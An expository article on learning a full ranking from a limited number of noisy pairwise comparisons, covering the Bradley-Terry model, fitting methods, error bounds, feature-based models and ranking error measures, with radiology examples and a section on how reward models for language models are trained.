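# Learning a full ranking from a limited number of pairwise comparisons, and why minimising regret can miss the order

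## What is being learned, and what does a fixed budget change?

Ranking from pairwise comparisons means putting a set of items in order by repeatedly asking which of two is better. Psychologists and statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1920s, and people now use these comparisons to rate chess players, test foods, grade images and train language models. The answers are noisy because judges contradict each other and themselves. Each answer also takes somebody's time, and there are usually far more pairs than anyone could ask about, so the number of answers is limited. The task is to get as much of the order right as that number allows.

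Suppose a radiology department wants to rank 200 chest X-rays by how severe the disease looks. Radiologists could grade each image on a scale, but their grades often differ. In *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19 pneumonia, three radiologists scored the same 85 X-rays. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.48, where 0 means raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree.

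People who assess medical images agree more when they say which of two images looks worse than when they rate each image separately. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, in which raters disagreed about which class an image belonged to but were much more likely to agree about which of two images showed the more severe disease. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024) had five radiologists and a resident judge the quality of abdominal CT scans both ways. On a five-point scale, some observers rarely gave anything but 3 or 4, and occasionally one gave a 2 where another gave a 5. When the same six people compared scans in pairs, their agreement (measured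 by an intraclass correlation, which is 1 at perfect agreement) rose from 0.665 to 0.785 for a set of clearly different scans, and from 0.276 to 0.562 for a set of similar ones.

One of the six observers gave nearly every scan a 4, yet ranked the scans in much the same order on two occasions at least two weeks apart. That observer could see differences that the grading scale was too coarse to show. But another observer was less consistent when comparing scans than when grading them, and comparing took about three times as long.

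Comparing every pair takes too long when there are many items. Among $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, because each item can meet $n-1$ others and that count includes every pair twice. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs and 200 items make 19,900. An annotator working with Jang and colleagues compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 brain scans in about 25 minutes, or just over a second per pair. At that speed 19,900 pairs would take nearly seven hours, and that would give only one opinion per pair, on a question that can be answered at a glance. In *CSAW-M* (Sorkhei, Azavedo and colleagues, 2021), five radiologists compared mammograms by judging in which of two it would be harder to be certain that there was no tumour. They fully sorted a test set of a few hundred images. The 10,020 images meant for public release make some 50 million pairs, and even an efficient sorting procedure would have taken too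 long, so the radiologists placed each image in one of eight levels instead.

### Items, scores and noisy answers

An item is anything somebody wants to rank: an X-ray, a chess player, a language model's response. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each item $i$ has a score, here written $s_i$, a real number that nobody observes. The true order is the order of the scores, and there are no ties. The paper's motivating example is also a radiologist with a collection of X-rays. "Better" means whatever the question asks about, so the "best" X-ray may well be the one with the worst disease.

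An answer to a comparison gives evidence about two scores, but not proof. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that one person, judging the same pair on different occasions, does not always give the same answer. He proposed that each look at an item produces a momentary impression, which fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge reports whichever item makes the stronger impression. The fluctuations seldom reverse the answer when two items are far apart but often do when they are close together, so the proportion of answers in favour of one item indicates how far it stands above the other.

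To turn that idea into a formula one needs a curve that converts a difference of scores into a probability. The usual choice is the logistic function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z = 0$. The Bradley-Terry model applies it to the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

With equal scores each item wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher item a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. The same model has an older form in terms of strengths, which are positive numbers $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$:

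$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by $\pi_i$ gives back the logistic form. Strengths are easier to read as odds. An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three times out of four.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Ranking X-rays by severity therefore does not show whether the mildest case is healthy. Similarly, Hoeijmakers and colleagues point out that a hospital cannot tell from a ranking of image quality whether a scan is good enough for a diagnosis.

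The model also links the odds for different pairs. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the whole model can be derived from this rule. A table with a separate probability for every pair of 200 items would hold 19,900 unknown numbers, whereas the Bradley-Terry model has 199, because each item has one score and one of the scores can be fixed at zero. This reduction allows answers about some pairs to settle the order of pairs that nobody has asked about, once a statistical procedure has estimated the scores. But the rule is a strong assumption, and it is the method's main weakness because real judges need not obey it.

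Thurstone's version uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits. Ernst Zermelo proposed the logistic version in the late 1920s to rate chess players in tournaments where some had met more often than others. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then saw little work for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the model independently in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to experiments on taste and smell, and remarks that various authors had "discovered and rediscovered" the model.

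### Three goals for the same data

A list of pairs, with the winner of each, can serve quite different purposes.

Sometimes the goal is to find only the best item. A team choosing one design out of fifty does not need the order of the other forty-nine, and does not care how many poor designs its testers looked at along the way. A related goal is to find the best $k$ items, such as the ten X-rays that most need a second opinion.

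In other settings, making a comparison can itself cause a loss. For example, a website might show each visitor two search results and record which one the visitor prefers. A visitor who gets two bad results is worse off, whatever the site learns from the click. The goal is then to learn while keeping regret small, where regret is the total value lost over all rounds by showing items other than the best one. Researchers call this kind of problem a dueling bandit. In each round, the learner picks two items and sees only which one won.

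The department with 200 X-rays wants the full ranking. Bergström and colleagues distinguish this goal from the other two and measure success by the share of pairs that the final ranking puts in the wrong order. Every pair has the same weight, so a mistake about places 140 and 141 counts as much as one about places 1 and 2.

Suppose two X-rays have both lost most of their comparisons, so neither is plausibly the most severe. Someone looking for the most severe case has little reason to compare them. On the website, showing a pair like that would disappoint one more visitor. But the order of the two is still unknown, so someone who needs the full ranking may need that comparison.

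### Budgets, guarantees and the choice of pairs

Under a fixed budget, the number of comparisons is set in advance and the aim is to make the final error as small as possible. Annotation projects often work this way. *SAVOIAS* (2018), a collection of images rated for visual complexity, used 4,000 of the 19,900 possible comparisons in each category of 200 images, so each image appeared in 40 comparisons on average. Bergström and colleagues allow 2,000 comparisons in a simulated task with 200 X-rays.

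The alternative, fixed confidence, is to set the permitted chance of error in advance, say a 5 per cent chance that the ranking contains any mistake, and try to meet that limit with the fewest comparisons. Nobody knows beforehand how many that will take, and a near tie can make the number very large. If two scores differ by 0.01, the Bradley-Terry model gives the higher item a 50.25 per cent chance of winning each comparison. A majority vote on that pair alone would need roughly a hundred thousand comparisons to identify the higher item 95 times in 100.

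With 2,000 answers for 200 items, it would make no sense to insist on settling that pair. Getting it wrong misorders one pair in 19,900, and the same answers could settle many other pairs whose scores lie further apart. Under a fixed budget, every answer used on one pair is unavailable for the others. The drawback is that the procedure stops when the budget runs out, whether or not the order is any good by then, and it need not come with a guarantee.

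A fixed budget of 2,000 comparisons also differs from 2,000 rounds of a bandit problem. A learner that minimises regret is judged on the items it shows in every round. When the goal is to find the full order, only the final ranking is judged, and each comparison uses the same amount of the budget whichever two items are in it.

Pairs can be chosen without looking at any answers. *SAVOIAS* chose them at random, but made images that had already appeared less likely to come up again. Such a list is easy to divide among many annotators working at once. Another method, active selection, uses earlier answers to choose the next pair. Hoeijmakers and colleagues did this with a sorting algorithm, which reduced the 1,225 possible pairs among 50 scans to about 220. Each observer saw a different series of pairs because their answers differed.

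Sorting saves so many comparisons because it treats every answer as correct. Once an observer has preferred scan A to B and B to C, the algorithm infers that A beats C without comparing them. Hoeijmakers and colleagues concede that this approach suits numbers better than subjective judgements, where preferences can be circular. A learner that treats answers as noisy can repeat a comparison when the evidence about that pair is still weak. It then has to select which uncertain pairs to compare again within the remaining budget, and the best selection depends on which of the goals it serves.

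### Why this matters for reward models

Developers of language models collect comparisons of the same kind. An annotator reads a prompt, the text a user gives to the model, and picks the better of two responses to it. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a number. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the reward model's number as the score. Because the reward model computes this number from the text, it can also rate responses that nobody has compared. Developers then use the numbers to pick one response out of several, or to train the language model towards responses with higher numbers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators' time is limited here too, so someone has to choose which responses they compare. A language model in the middle of its training produces many mediocre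 responses, and the reward model has to rank these correctly for training to move in the right direction. Comparisons between a poor response and a worse one are therefore useful for training, though they may seem wasted if only the best response matters.

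## How is a Bradley-Terry model fitted from few comparisons?

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the collected answers most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. This is routine when each item has been compared many times. With few comparisons, a finite estimate may not exist, and if it does, its errors can be larger than the gaps between the items' scores. Both problems depend on which pairs were compared as well as on the number of comparisons.

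Suppose radiologists compare X-rays A and B ten times and pick A as the more severe seven times. They also compare B and C ten times and pick B six times. They never compare A and C.

### Observed wins and expected wins

Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times item $i$ beat item $j$, and $m_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ for the number of times they met. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. The logarithm of that product is the log-likelihood:

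$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big[ w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j) + w_{ji} \log\big(1 - \sigma(s_i - s_j)\big) \Big].$$

The derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, and the derivative of $\log(1 - \sigma(z))$ is $-\sigma(z)$. Collecting the terms that contain $s_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \big[ w_{ij} - m_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) \big].$$

This is the number of comparisons item $i$ won, minus the number the model expects it to win at the current scores. If an item has won more often than expected, raising its score improves the fit. At the maximum, expected and actual wins agree for every item. The log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. Any method that keeps increasing it therefore ends up at the same fit, if one exists.

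A won seven of its ten comparisons with B, so the fitted model must have $\sigma(s_A - s_B) = 0.7$, which puts A ahead of B by $\log(7/3)$, or 0.85. C won four of its ten comparisons with B, which puts B ahead of C by $\log(6/4)$, or 0.41. A's lead over C is the sum of these gaps, 1.25, so the model gives A a 0.78 chance of beating C even though the two were never compared.

### Zermelo's iteration

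These gaps can be calculated directly from the win rates because the comparisons form a chain. Usually the comparison graph, which has a node for each item and an edge for each pair compared, contains loops. The win rates around a loop are rarely exactly consistent, so a computer has to find the best-fitting scores by repeated approximation.

Zermelo's method uses the strengths $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$. Let $W_i$ be the total number of wins of item $i$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $W_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$, and dividing by the sum that multiplies $\pi_i$ gives

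$$\pi_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}.$$

The procedure starts with every strength at 1, computes the right-hand side for each item, uses the results as the new strengths, and repeats until they settle. In the example, A has 7 wins, B has 9 and C has 4. Their strengths are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.8 after one round, and 1.61, 0.88 and 0.68 after two. By then the ratio of A's strength to B's has risen from 1 to 1.83, and it eventually converges to 7/3. It takes nine rounds to bring both score gaps within 0.01 of their final values.

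Zermelo's iteration always converges when a finite estimate exists, but *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that it can be slow in practice. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), Newman rearranged the same equation into

$$\pi_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\pi_j/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)},$$

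which leads to identical estimates, in some cases over a hundred times faster. With the three X-rays, updating A, then B, then C, it reaches the exact ratios in the second round. For a single fit of 200 items the difference hardly matters. It matters more to a learner that refits the model after every answer in order to choose the next pair.

The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies, for example by making the scores sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers constraints that set a weighted sum of the scores to zero, provided the weights do not themselves sum to zero. The choice of constraint does not affect whether an estimate exists. If the comparison graph has two unconnected parts, one constraint is not enough, because all the scores in one part can be raised or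 lowered together without changing the fit. The comparisons then give no information about how to order items in different parts.

### When no finite estimate exists

Suppose the radiologists had picked A over B all ten times. The model's probability that A wins is below 1 for any finite gap between the scores, so A's expected number of wins is always below ten. The gradient for A's score is therefore always positive, and the score rises without limit. Similarly, the score of an item that has lost every comparison falls without limit.

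As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains, Ford proved in 1957 that finite estimates exist only if the items cannot be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. An equivalent test is to draw an arrow from winner to loser for each comparison and check whether you can follow the arrows from any item to any other.

Connecting all the items by comparisons is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that one can check Ford's condition only once the results are in. Before then, one can only say how likely it is to be met. In the three-item chain, each item in a compared pair must beat the other at least once. If the true win probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, this fails to happen about 3 times in 100 with ten comparisons per pair, and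 about 55 times in 100 with three.

An unbeaten item's infinite score can be a problem even for someone who only wants an order, although such an item plausibly belongs at the top. An item that won its only comparison would rank above one that won 19 out of 20, and two unbeaten items that never met would have no order between them.

The usual repair is a ridge penalty, which charges the fit for large scores. Instead of $\ell(s)$, one maximises

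$$\ell(s) - \lambda \sum_i s_i^2, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The penalty adds $-2\lambda s_i$ to the gradient for item $i$, so an unbeaten item's score stops rising where this term balances its surplus of wins. A Bayesian reaches the same estimate with a prior in which the scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance $1/(2\lambda)$. Bergström and colleagues show this equivalence for a variance of 1, or $\lambda = 1/2$. With that penalty, and against opponents fixed at a score of 0, an item with one win from one comparison scores 0.40 and an item with 19 wins from 20 scores 1.81, so the better-tested item now ranks first.

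The penalty also pulls scores closer together when they could have been fitted without it. In the A-B-C example, it reduces the gaps from 0.85 and 0.41 to 0.62 and 0.25. The order stays the same, but the fitted probabilities move towards one half.

A more serious objection, raised by Li and Xu (2026) in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, is that when one side has won every comparison, the size of the estimated gap depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. If A beats B ten times out of ten and there are no other items, $\lambda = 1/2$ gives a gap of 2.1 and $\lambda = 1/20$ gives 3.9. The ten results support only the claim that A is probably better, and they put no upper limit on how much better. Li and Xu discuss another remedy, Firth's correction, which also keeps the estimates finite. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the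 log-likelihood, but the resulting function is generally not concave and may have several peaks.

### How precise is a score difference?

Once a finite estimate exists, its precision depends on how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak. A second round of differentiation measures this. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so with $p_{ij} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$ each compared pair contributes a weight

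$$c_{ij} = m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij}).$$

The matrix of second derivatives, with its sign reversed, has $-c_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and on its diagonal the sum of the weights of all the pairs that include item $i$. This is the Fisher information. It is also what graph theorists call the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with $c_{ij}$ as the weight of each edge. For the three X-rays, $c_{AB} = 10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 2.1$ and $c_{BC} = 10 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 2.4$, so

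$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & -2.1 & 0 \\ -2.1 & 4.5 & -2.4 \\ 0 & -2.4 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A comparison between two items with equal scores adds 0.25 to the weight of the edge between them. If their scores are 3 apart, it adds only 0.045, because the result is nearly certain in advance.

Every row of $L$ sums to zero, which is the unidentified constant showing up again, and so $L$ has no ordinary inverse. Its pseudoinverse $L^{+}$, which ignores that one direction, takes the inverse's place. With $e_i$ for the vector that has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the approximate variance of an estimated difference is

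$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat s_i - \hat s_j) \approx (e_i - e_j)^{\top} L^{+} (e_i - e_j) = R_{ij}.$$

If each edge of the comparison graph is a wire with conductance $c_{ij}$ (resistance $1/c_{ij}$), then $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between items $i$ and $j$, which is the resistance a meter would show if connected to both. Resistances along a single path add up, and extra paths between the two items lower $R_{ij}$.

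In the example, the resistance is $1/2.1 = 0.476$ between A and B and $1/2.4 = 0.417$ between B and C. The only path from A to C runs through B, so its resistance is the sum, 0.893. The square roots of these resistances are the standard errors.

| Pair | Comparisons | Estimated gap | Standard error | Chance the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 0.85 | 0.690 | 11% |
| B and C | 10 | 0.41 | 0.645 | 26% |
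| A and C | 0 | 1.25 | 0.945 | 9% |

The last column gives the probability that the true gap is below zero, assuming that the gap is normally distributed around the estimate and with no prior opinion about its size. Twenty answers are few for a normal approximation, but for the pairs that were compared directly, an exact calculation that starts by assuming every win probability is equally likely gives 11 and 27 per cent.

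The order is most certain for the pair that nobody compared. That pair has the largest standard error of the three, but its gap exceeds the others by an even greater proportion. This certainty comes entirely from the model's assumption that gaps add up.

If A and C were compared ten more times and A won at the predicted rate, the new edge would have conductance 1.73 and would cut the standard error for A and C from 0.945 to 0.59. The standard error for A and B would also fall, from 0.69 to 0.57, without any new comparisons between them, because the circuit would then have a second path from A to B.

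The layout matters far more with many items. If 200 X-rays have scores that lie close together, every comparison is nearly a coin toss. Arranging them in a chain and comparing each neighbouring pair ten times takes 1,990 comparisons. Each link has a resistance of 0.4, so the estimated difference in score between the two ends has a variance of about 80 and a standard error of 8.9. Spreading 2,000 comparisons over random pairs, with each X-ray appearing in 20, reduces the standard error for a typical pair to about 0.65.

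### An error bound for any comparison graph

Effective resistance gives the variance only approximately, because it treats the log-likelihood as a parabola around its peak. The approximation improves as comparisons accumulate, but a large ranking may have thousands of items with few comparisons each. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved in October 2026 how large the error can then be. Let $\kappa$ be the difference between the highest and lowest true score, and let $\lambda_2$ be the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$ at the true scores. This eigenvalue is small when only a few comparisons link one large part of the graph to the rest. If $\kappa$ stays bounded and $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$, then for large $n$, with probability at least $1 - 1/n^2$, all pairs at once satisfy

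$$\big|(\hat s_i - \hat s_j) - (s_i - s_j)\big| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{e^{\kappa} R_{ij} \log n} \;+\; \frac{e^{\kappa} (\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. The square root is essentially the pair's own standard error, enlarged so that the bound holds for all pairs at once. The fraction bounds the error of the parabolic approximation, and it is the same for every pair because it depends on how well connected the whole graph is.

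Earlier bounds of this kind needed the comparisons to be spread fairly evenly over the items, or imposed conditions that are hard to check on a given graph. This bound allows some items to have many times more comparisons than others. Han and colleagues also show that the fraction cannot be dropped. In their example, two items are each compared $L_n$ times with every one of the other $n-2$ items, but never with each other. The estimated gap between the two is then too wide by about $3/(4L_n)$, however many other items there are, while the random error shrinks as $n$ grows. An ordinary confidence interval around the gap therefore becomes too narrow and misses the true gap too often. The bias does less harm to the ranking than to the interval, because widening the gap does not reverse the order.

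With budgets this small, the bound is more useful as a guide than as a guarantee. For 200 items with 20 random comparisons each, $\lambda_2$ is roughly 3 and $(\log n)^2$ is 28. The fraction alone is then more than 9, which is wider than the range of most sets of scores, even before including the factor $e^{\kappa}$ and the unknown constant. In Han and colleagues' own simulations, which drew scores from a range 3 wide, the largest error over all pairs averaged 4.08 when each of 2,048 items was compared with about 34 others. It still averaged 2.31 with 16,384 items and about 96 comparisons each.

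The fitted model does much better on typical pairs. Han and colleagues fitted it to the graph of 124,005 professional tennis matches between 1,076 men from 1980 to 2024, who each played between 21 and 1,503 matches. They then treated the fitted scores as the truth and simulated every match 1,000 times. Errors grew with the square root of the effective resistance, in line with the theory. For nine pairs of players, four of which had never met, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true difference in scores between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent of the time. Because the simulated results came from a Bradley-Terry model, this test supports the resistance formula but doesn't show whether tennis follows the model.

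The bound grows with $e^{\kappa}$, so it becomes useless when scores range widely. A learner that chooses its pairs adaptively can avoid this problem. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns the strengths to a fixed accuracy using on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons, with no limit on the ratio between strengths.

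### Scores computed from features

So far every item has had its own free score, so an item that nobody has compared has no estimate. Often the items themselves provide information about their scores. For example, two X-ray images that look alike probably deserve similar scores. Bergström and colleagues describe each item by a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers, its features, and compute the score as a weighted sum $s_i = \theta^{\top} x_i$. The fit has to learn only the weights $\theta$, which are the same for all items.

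Number the comparisons from 1 to $T$. Let $z_t$ be the features of the first item in comparison $t$ minus those of the second, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the first item won and 0 if it lost. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ c_t \log \sigma(\theta^{\top} z_t) + (1 - c_t) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\theta^{\top} z_t)\big) \Big].$$

The formula in the main text of Bergström and colleagues' paper omits the second logarithm, but their proof uses the correct version. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, and standard software fits it. The gradient again compares answers with expectations, $\sum_t (c_t - \sigma(\theta^{\top} z_t))\, z_t$. The Fisher information becomes a $d \times d$ matrix,

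$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sigma(\theta^{\top} z_t)\big(1 - \sigma(\theta^{\top} z_t)\big)\, z_t z_t^{\top},$$

and the variance of a predicted score difference is approximately $z^{\top} H^{-1} z$, where $z$ is the feature difference of the pair in question. Giving each item a feature of its own, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for the rest, turns $H$ back into the Laplacian $L$.

Bergström and colleagues simulated a task with 200 X-rays and used a pretrained neural network to reduce each image to 35 features. The model then has 35 unknowns, instead of the 200 it would have if each image had its own score, so a budget of 2,000 comparisons provides 57 per unknown instead of 10. The variance grows with the number of features, $d$, rather than the number of items.

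Sharing the weights also means that the comparison graph need not be connected. Li and Xu give an example with four items whose features are (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0). Suppose we compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. If each item had its own free score, nothing would link the two pairs. With features, repeated comparisons of the first pair let us estimate $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, and those of the second pair let us estimate $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, which together give both weights and so the order of all four items. The weights can still go to infinity if one item in a pair wins every comparison, so the ridge penalty remains useful.

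A new X-ray can be ranked without any comparisons, because its score is computed from its features. This works best for items that resemble those the model was trained on. Bergström and colleagues trained the model on chest X-rays of the younger half of a group of patients, then used it to rank the older half by age. Every method they tried made more errors on the older half, even though the simulated answers followed the model exactly.

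### A correction for each item

Features can also leave out what the judges are looking at. If radiologists respond to a detail that none of the 35 numbers captures, no choice of $\theta$ will reproduce their order, and further comparisons will not help. Bergström and colleagues therefore add a separate correction $\zeta_i$ for each item:

$$s_i = \theta^{\top} x_i + \zeta_i.$$

They call this the hybrid model. It has $d + n$ parameters, which the answers alone cannot determine, since any change in $\theta$ can be offset by changing the corrections. Li and Xu describe a constraint that removes this ambiguity. The corrections must sum to zero, and must still sum to zero after each is multiplied by its item's value for any one feature. The corrections then contain only what a weighted sum of features cannot express. Bergström and colleagues use a ridge penalty instead. One shared weight that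 explains a pattern across hundreds of items incurs a smaller penalty than hundreds of separate corrections, so the fit relies on the features where they help. As answers about an item accumulate, its correction can grow.

They tested the three kinds of model on comparisons by human annotators, including judgements of who looked older in a set of 6,072 photographs. They measured how often each model's predictions differed from answers they had held back, because there was no true order to check against. The model that used only features improved quickly and then stalled. TrueSkill, a rating system that keeps a separate estimate for each item and ignores features, improved more slowly but kept improving. The hybrid improved as fast as the feature model and did not stall. When given useless features from an untrained network, the hybrid did about as well as TrueSkill.

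Another run started with 3,000 of the photographs and added the other 3,072 after 10,000 comparisons. TrueSkill's error jumped because it had no information about the new photographs. The feature model's error rose very slightly. The hybrid was in between, because it could place the new photographs roughly by their features but had not yet learned any corrections for them.

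## How is the error of a ranking measured?

Fitted scores put the items in an order, and the simplest way to judge that order is to count the pairs it gets wrong. Write $r_i$ for the true place of item $i$, counting from the top, and $\hat r_i$ for its place in the learned ranking. The ordering error is

$$E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big[(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)(r_i - r_j) < 0\big],$$

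where the bracket equals 1 if the two rankings put items $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. Each unordered pair counts once. A perfect ranking has an error of 0, a completely reversed one has an error of 1, and random shuffling gives 0.5 on average. For 200 X-rays, an error of 0.05 means that 995 of the 19,900 pairs are the wrong way round.

Many papers give Kendall's tau instead, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. That is $(1-E) - E$, so

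$$\tau = 1 - 2E.$$

A tau of 0.6 therefore means that 80 per cent of pairs are in the right order, not 60.

Scaling also varies between papers. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) divides the number of misordered pairs by $n$ instead of by the number of pairs. This scaling is useful because the average number of places by which items miss their true position (Spearman's footrule) is always between one and two times the resulting distance. With 200 X-rays, an ordering error of 0.05 means 995 misordered pairs and a distance of about 5, so the X-rays are on average about 5 to 10 places from where they belong.

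Exact recovery is a much stricter standard because it requires $E = 0$, so one swapped pair of neighbours counts as a failure, just as a random order does. Top-$k$ error is the share of the true best $k$ items that are missing from the learned best $k$. It is more lenient in one respect, since it does not depend on the order within the best $k$ or within the rest.

### Mistakes at the top and at the bottom

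Suppose the true order of six X-rays, from most to least severe, is A B C D E F. One ranking reverses the first three and another reverses the last three. Each has 3 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order.

| Measure | C B A D E F | A B C F E D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average places out of position | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Exact recovery | no | no |
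| Top-1 error | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 error | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top-3 error | 0 | 0 |
| NDCG over the first three places | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| NDCG over all six places | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The last two rows use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure for search engines. Each item has a grade for relevance, here from 5 for A down to 0 for F. The grade of the item in place $p$ is divided by $\log_2(p+1)$, so the first place counts in full and the third counts half. NDCG@$k$ is the sum of these values over the first $k$ places, divided by the largest sum any order could give. A perfect ranking therefore has an NDCG@$k$ of 1, whereas its error would be 0.

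A hospital that can treat only one patient immediately should prefer the second ranking. Someone studying how the disease progresses from mild to severe has no reason to prefer one over the other.

The choice of measure also affects which method of collecting comparisons looks best. In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare pairs of documents to rerank 100 search results, and scored the first ten places with NDCG@10. With 300 calls to the model, an algorithm that concentrates on the boundary of the top ten scored 66.1 per cent, and the best sorting algorithm scored 56.4. With 500 calls, one of the sorting algorithms was slightly ahead, at 68.2 to 67.0. These scores do not depend on the order of places 11 to 100, so we can't tell from them which method would give the better full ranking.

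### Score error is a different quantity

The ranking comes from estimated scores, but a fit whose scores are closer to the true ones can still produce a worse ranking, as these two fits to four X-rays show.

| | A | B | C | D | Typical score error | Ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 4.00 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 0.00 | | |
| First fit | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
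| Second fit | 7.00 | 2.05 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 2.12 | 0 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The first fit's scores are almost exact, but it swaps B and C, which is one pair in six. The second fit's score error is 60 times as large, yet its order is fully correct because A and D moved away from the other items without changing their ranks.

The second fit still estimates probabilities poorly. It gives A a 99 per cent chance of beating B, when the true chance is 88 per cent. Anyone who needs probabilities should therefore check that the fit is calibrated, meaning that items given a 70 per cent chance of winning win about 70 per cent of the time.

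Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, make the same distinction for reward models. Multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the squared error but not which response has the highest score. They also question whether a true numerical score exists when people supply only comparisons. But they show that a small share of misordered pairs does not guarantee a small loss of value, because the few mistakes may involve items that are far apart.

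How often an estimate reverses a pair depends on the size of the gap relative to its standard error. With the standard error of 0.65 found above for 200 X-rays of similar severity and 20 comparisons each, a true gap of 0.05 is reversed 47 per cent of the time and a gap of 1 is reversed 6 per cent of the time. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many comparisons, which barely helps with the near tie (44 per cent) but almost eliminates reversals of the larger gap (0.1 per cent). For the same reason, Chen and colleagues find that once there is enough data to tell neighbours apart, the best achievable ordering error falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, whereas score error never falls that fast.

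### Testing on held-out answers

All these measures except calibration need the true order or the true scores, which are usually unknown. The common substitute is to set aside some of the comparisons, fit the model to the rest, and count how often the ranking predicts the held-out answers. Bergström and colleagues did this in the tests on human judgements described above, setting aside 10 per cent of the comparisons.

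A perfect ranking does not predict every answer, because annotators sometimes choose the worse item. Let $p$ be the chance that the better item of a test pair wins. A ranking with the pair in the right order predicts the answer with probability $p$, and one with it in the wrong order does so with probability $1-p$. The expected accuracy is therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = \bar p \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{misordered pairs}} (2p - 1),$$

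where $m$ is the number of test pairs and $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ over them. If the better item wins 75 per cent of the time on average, a perfect ranking scores 75 per cent. This limit is the noise ceiling.

The formula also shows that held-out accuracy weights mistakes differently from ordering error. Reversing a pair with $p = 0.95$ lowers accuracy nine times as much as reversing one with $p = 0.55$. Suppose half the test pairs are clear ($p = 0.95$) and half are close ($p = 0.55$), which again makes the ceiling 75 per cent. A ranking that gets all the clear pairs and half the close ones right has an ordering error of 25 per cent and an accuracy of 72.5 per cent. Another ranking gets all the close pairs right and a tenth of the clear ones wrong. Its ordering error is 5 per cent, but its accuracy is lower, 70.5 per cent.

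Bergström and colleagues point out that, with enough test data, a ranking that minimises the held-out error also minimises the ordering error. This is true of the best possible ranking, but when two rankings are both imperfect, the one with the lower held-out error may not have the lower ordering error.

### How high is the ceiling?

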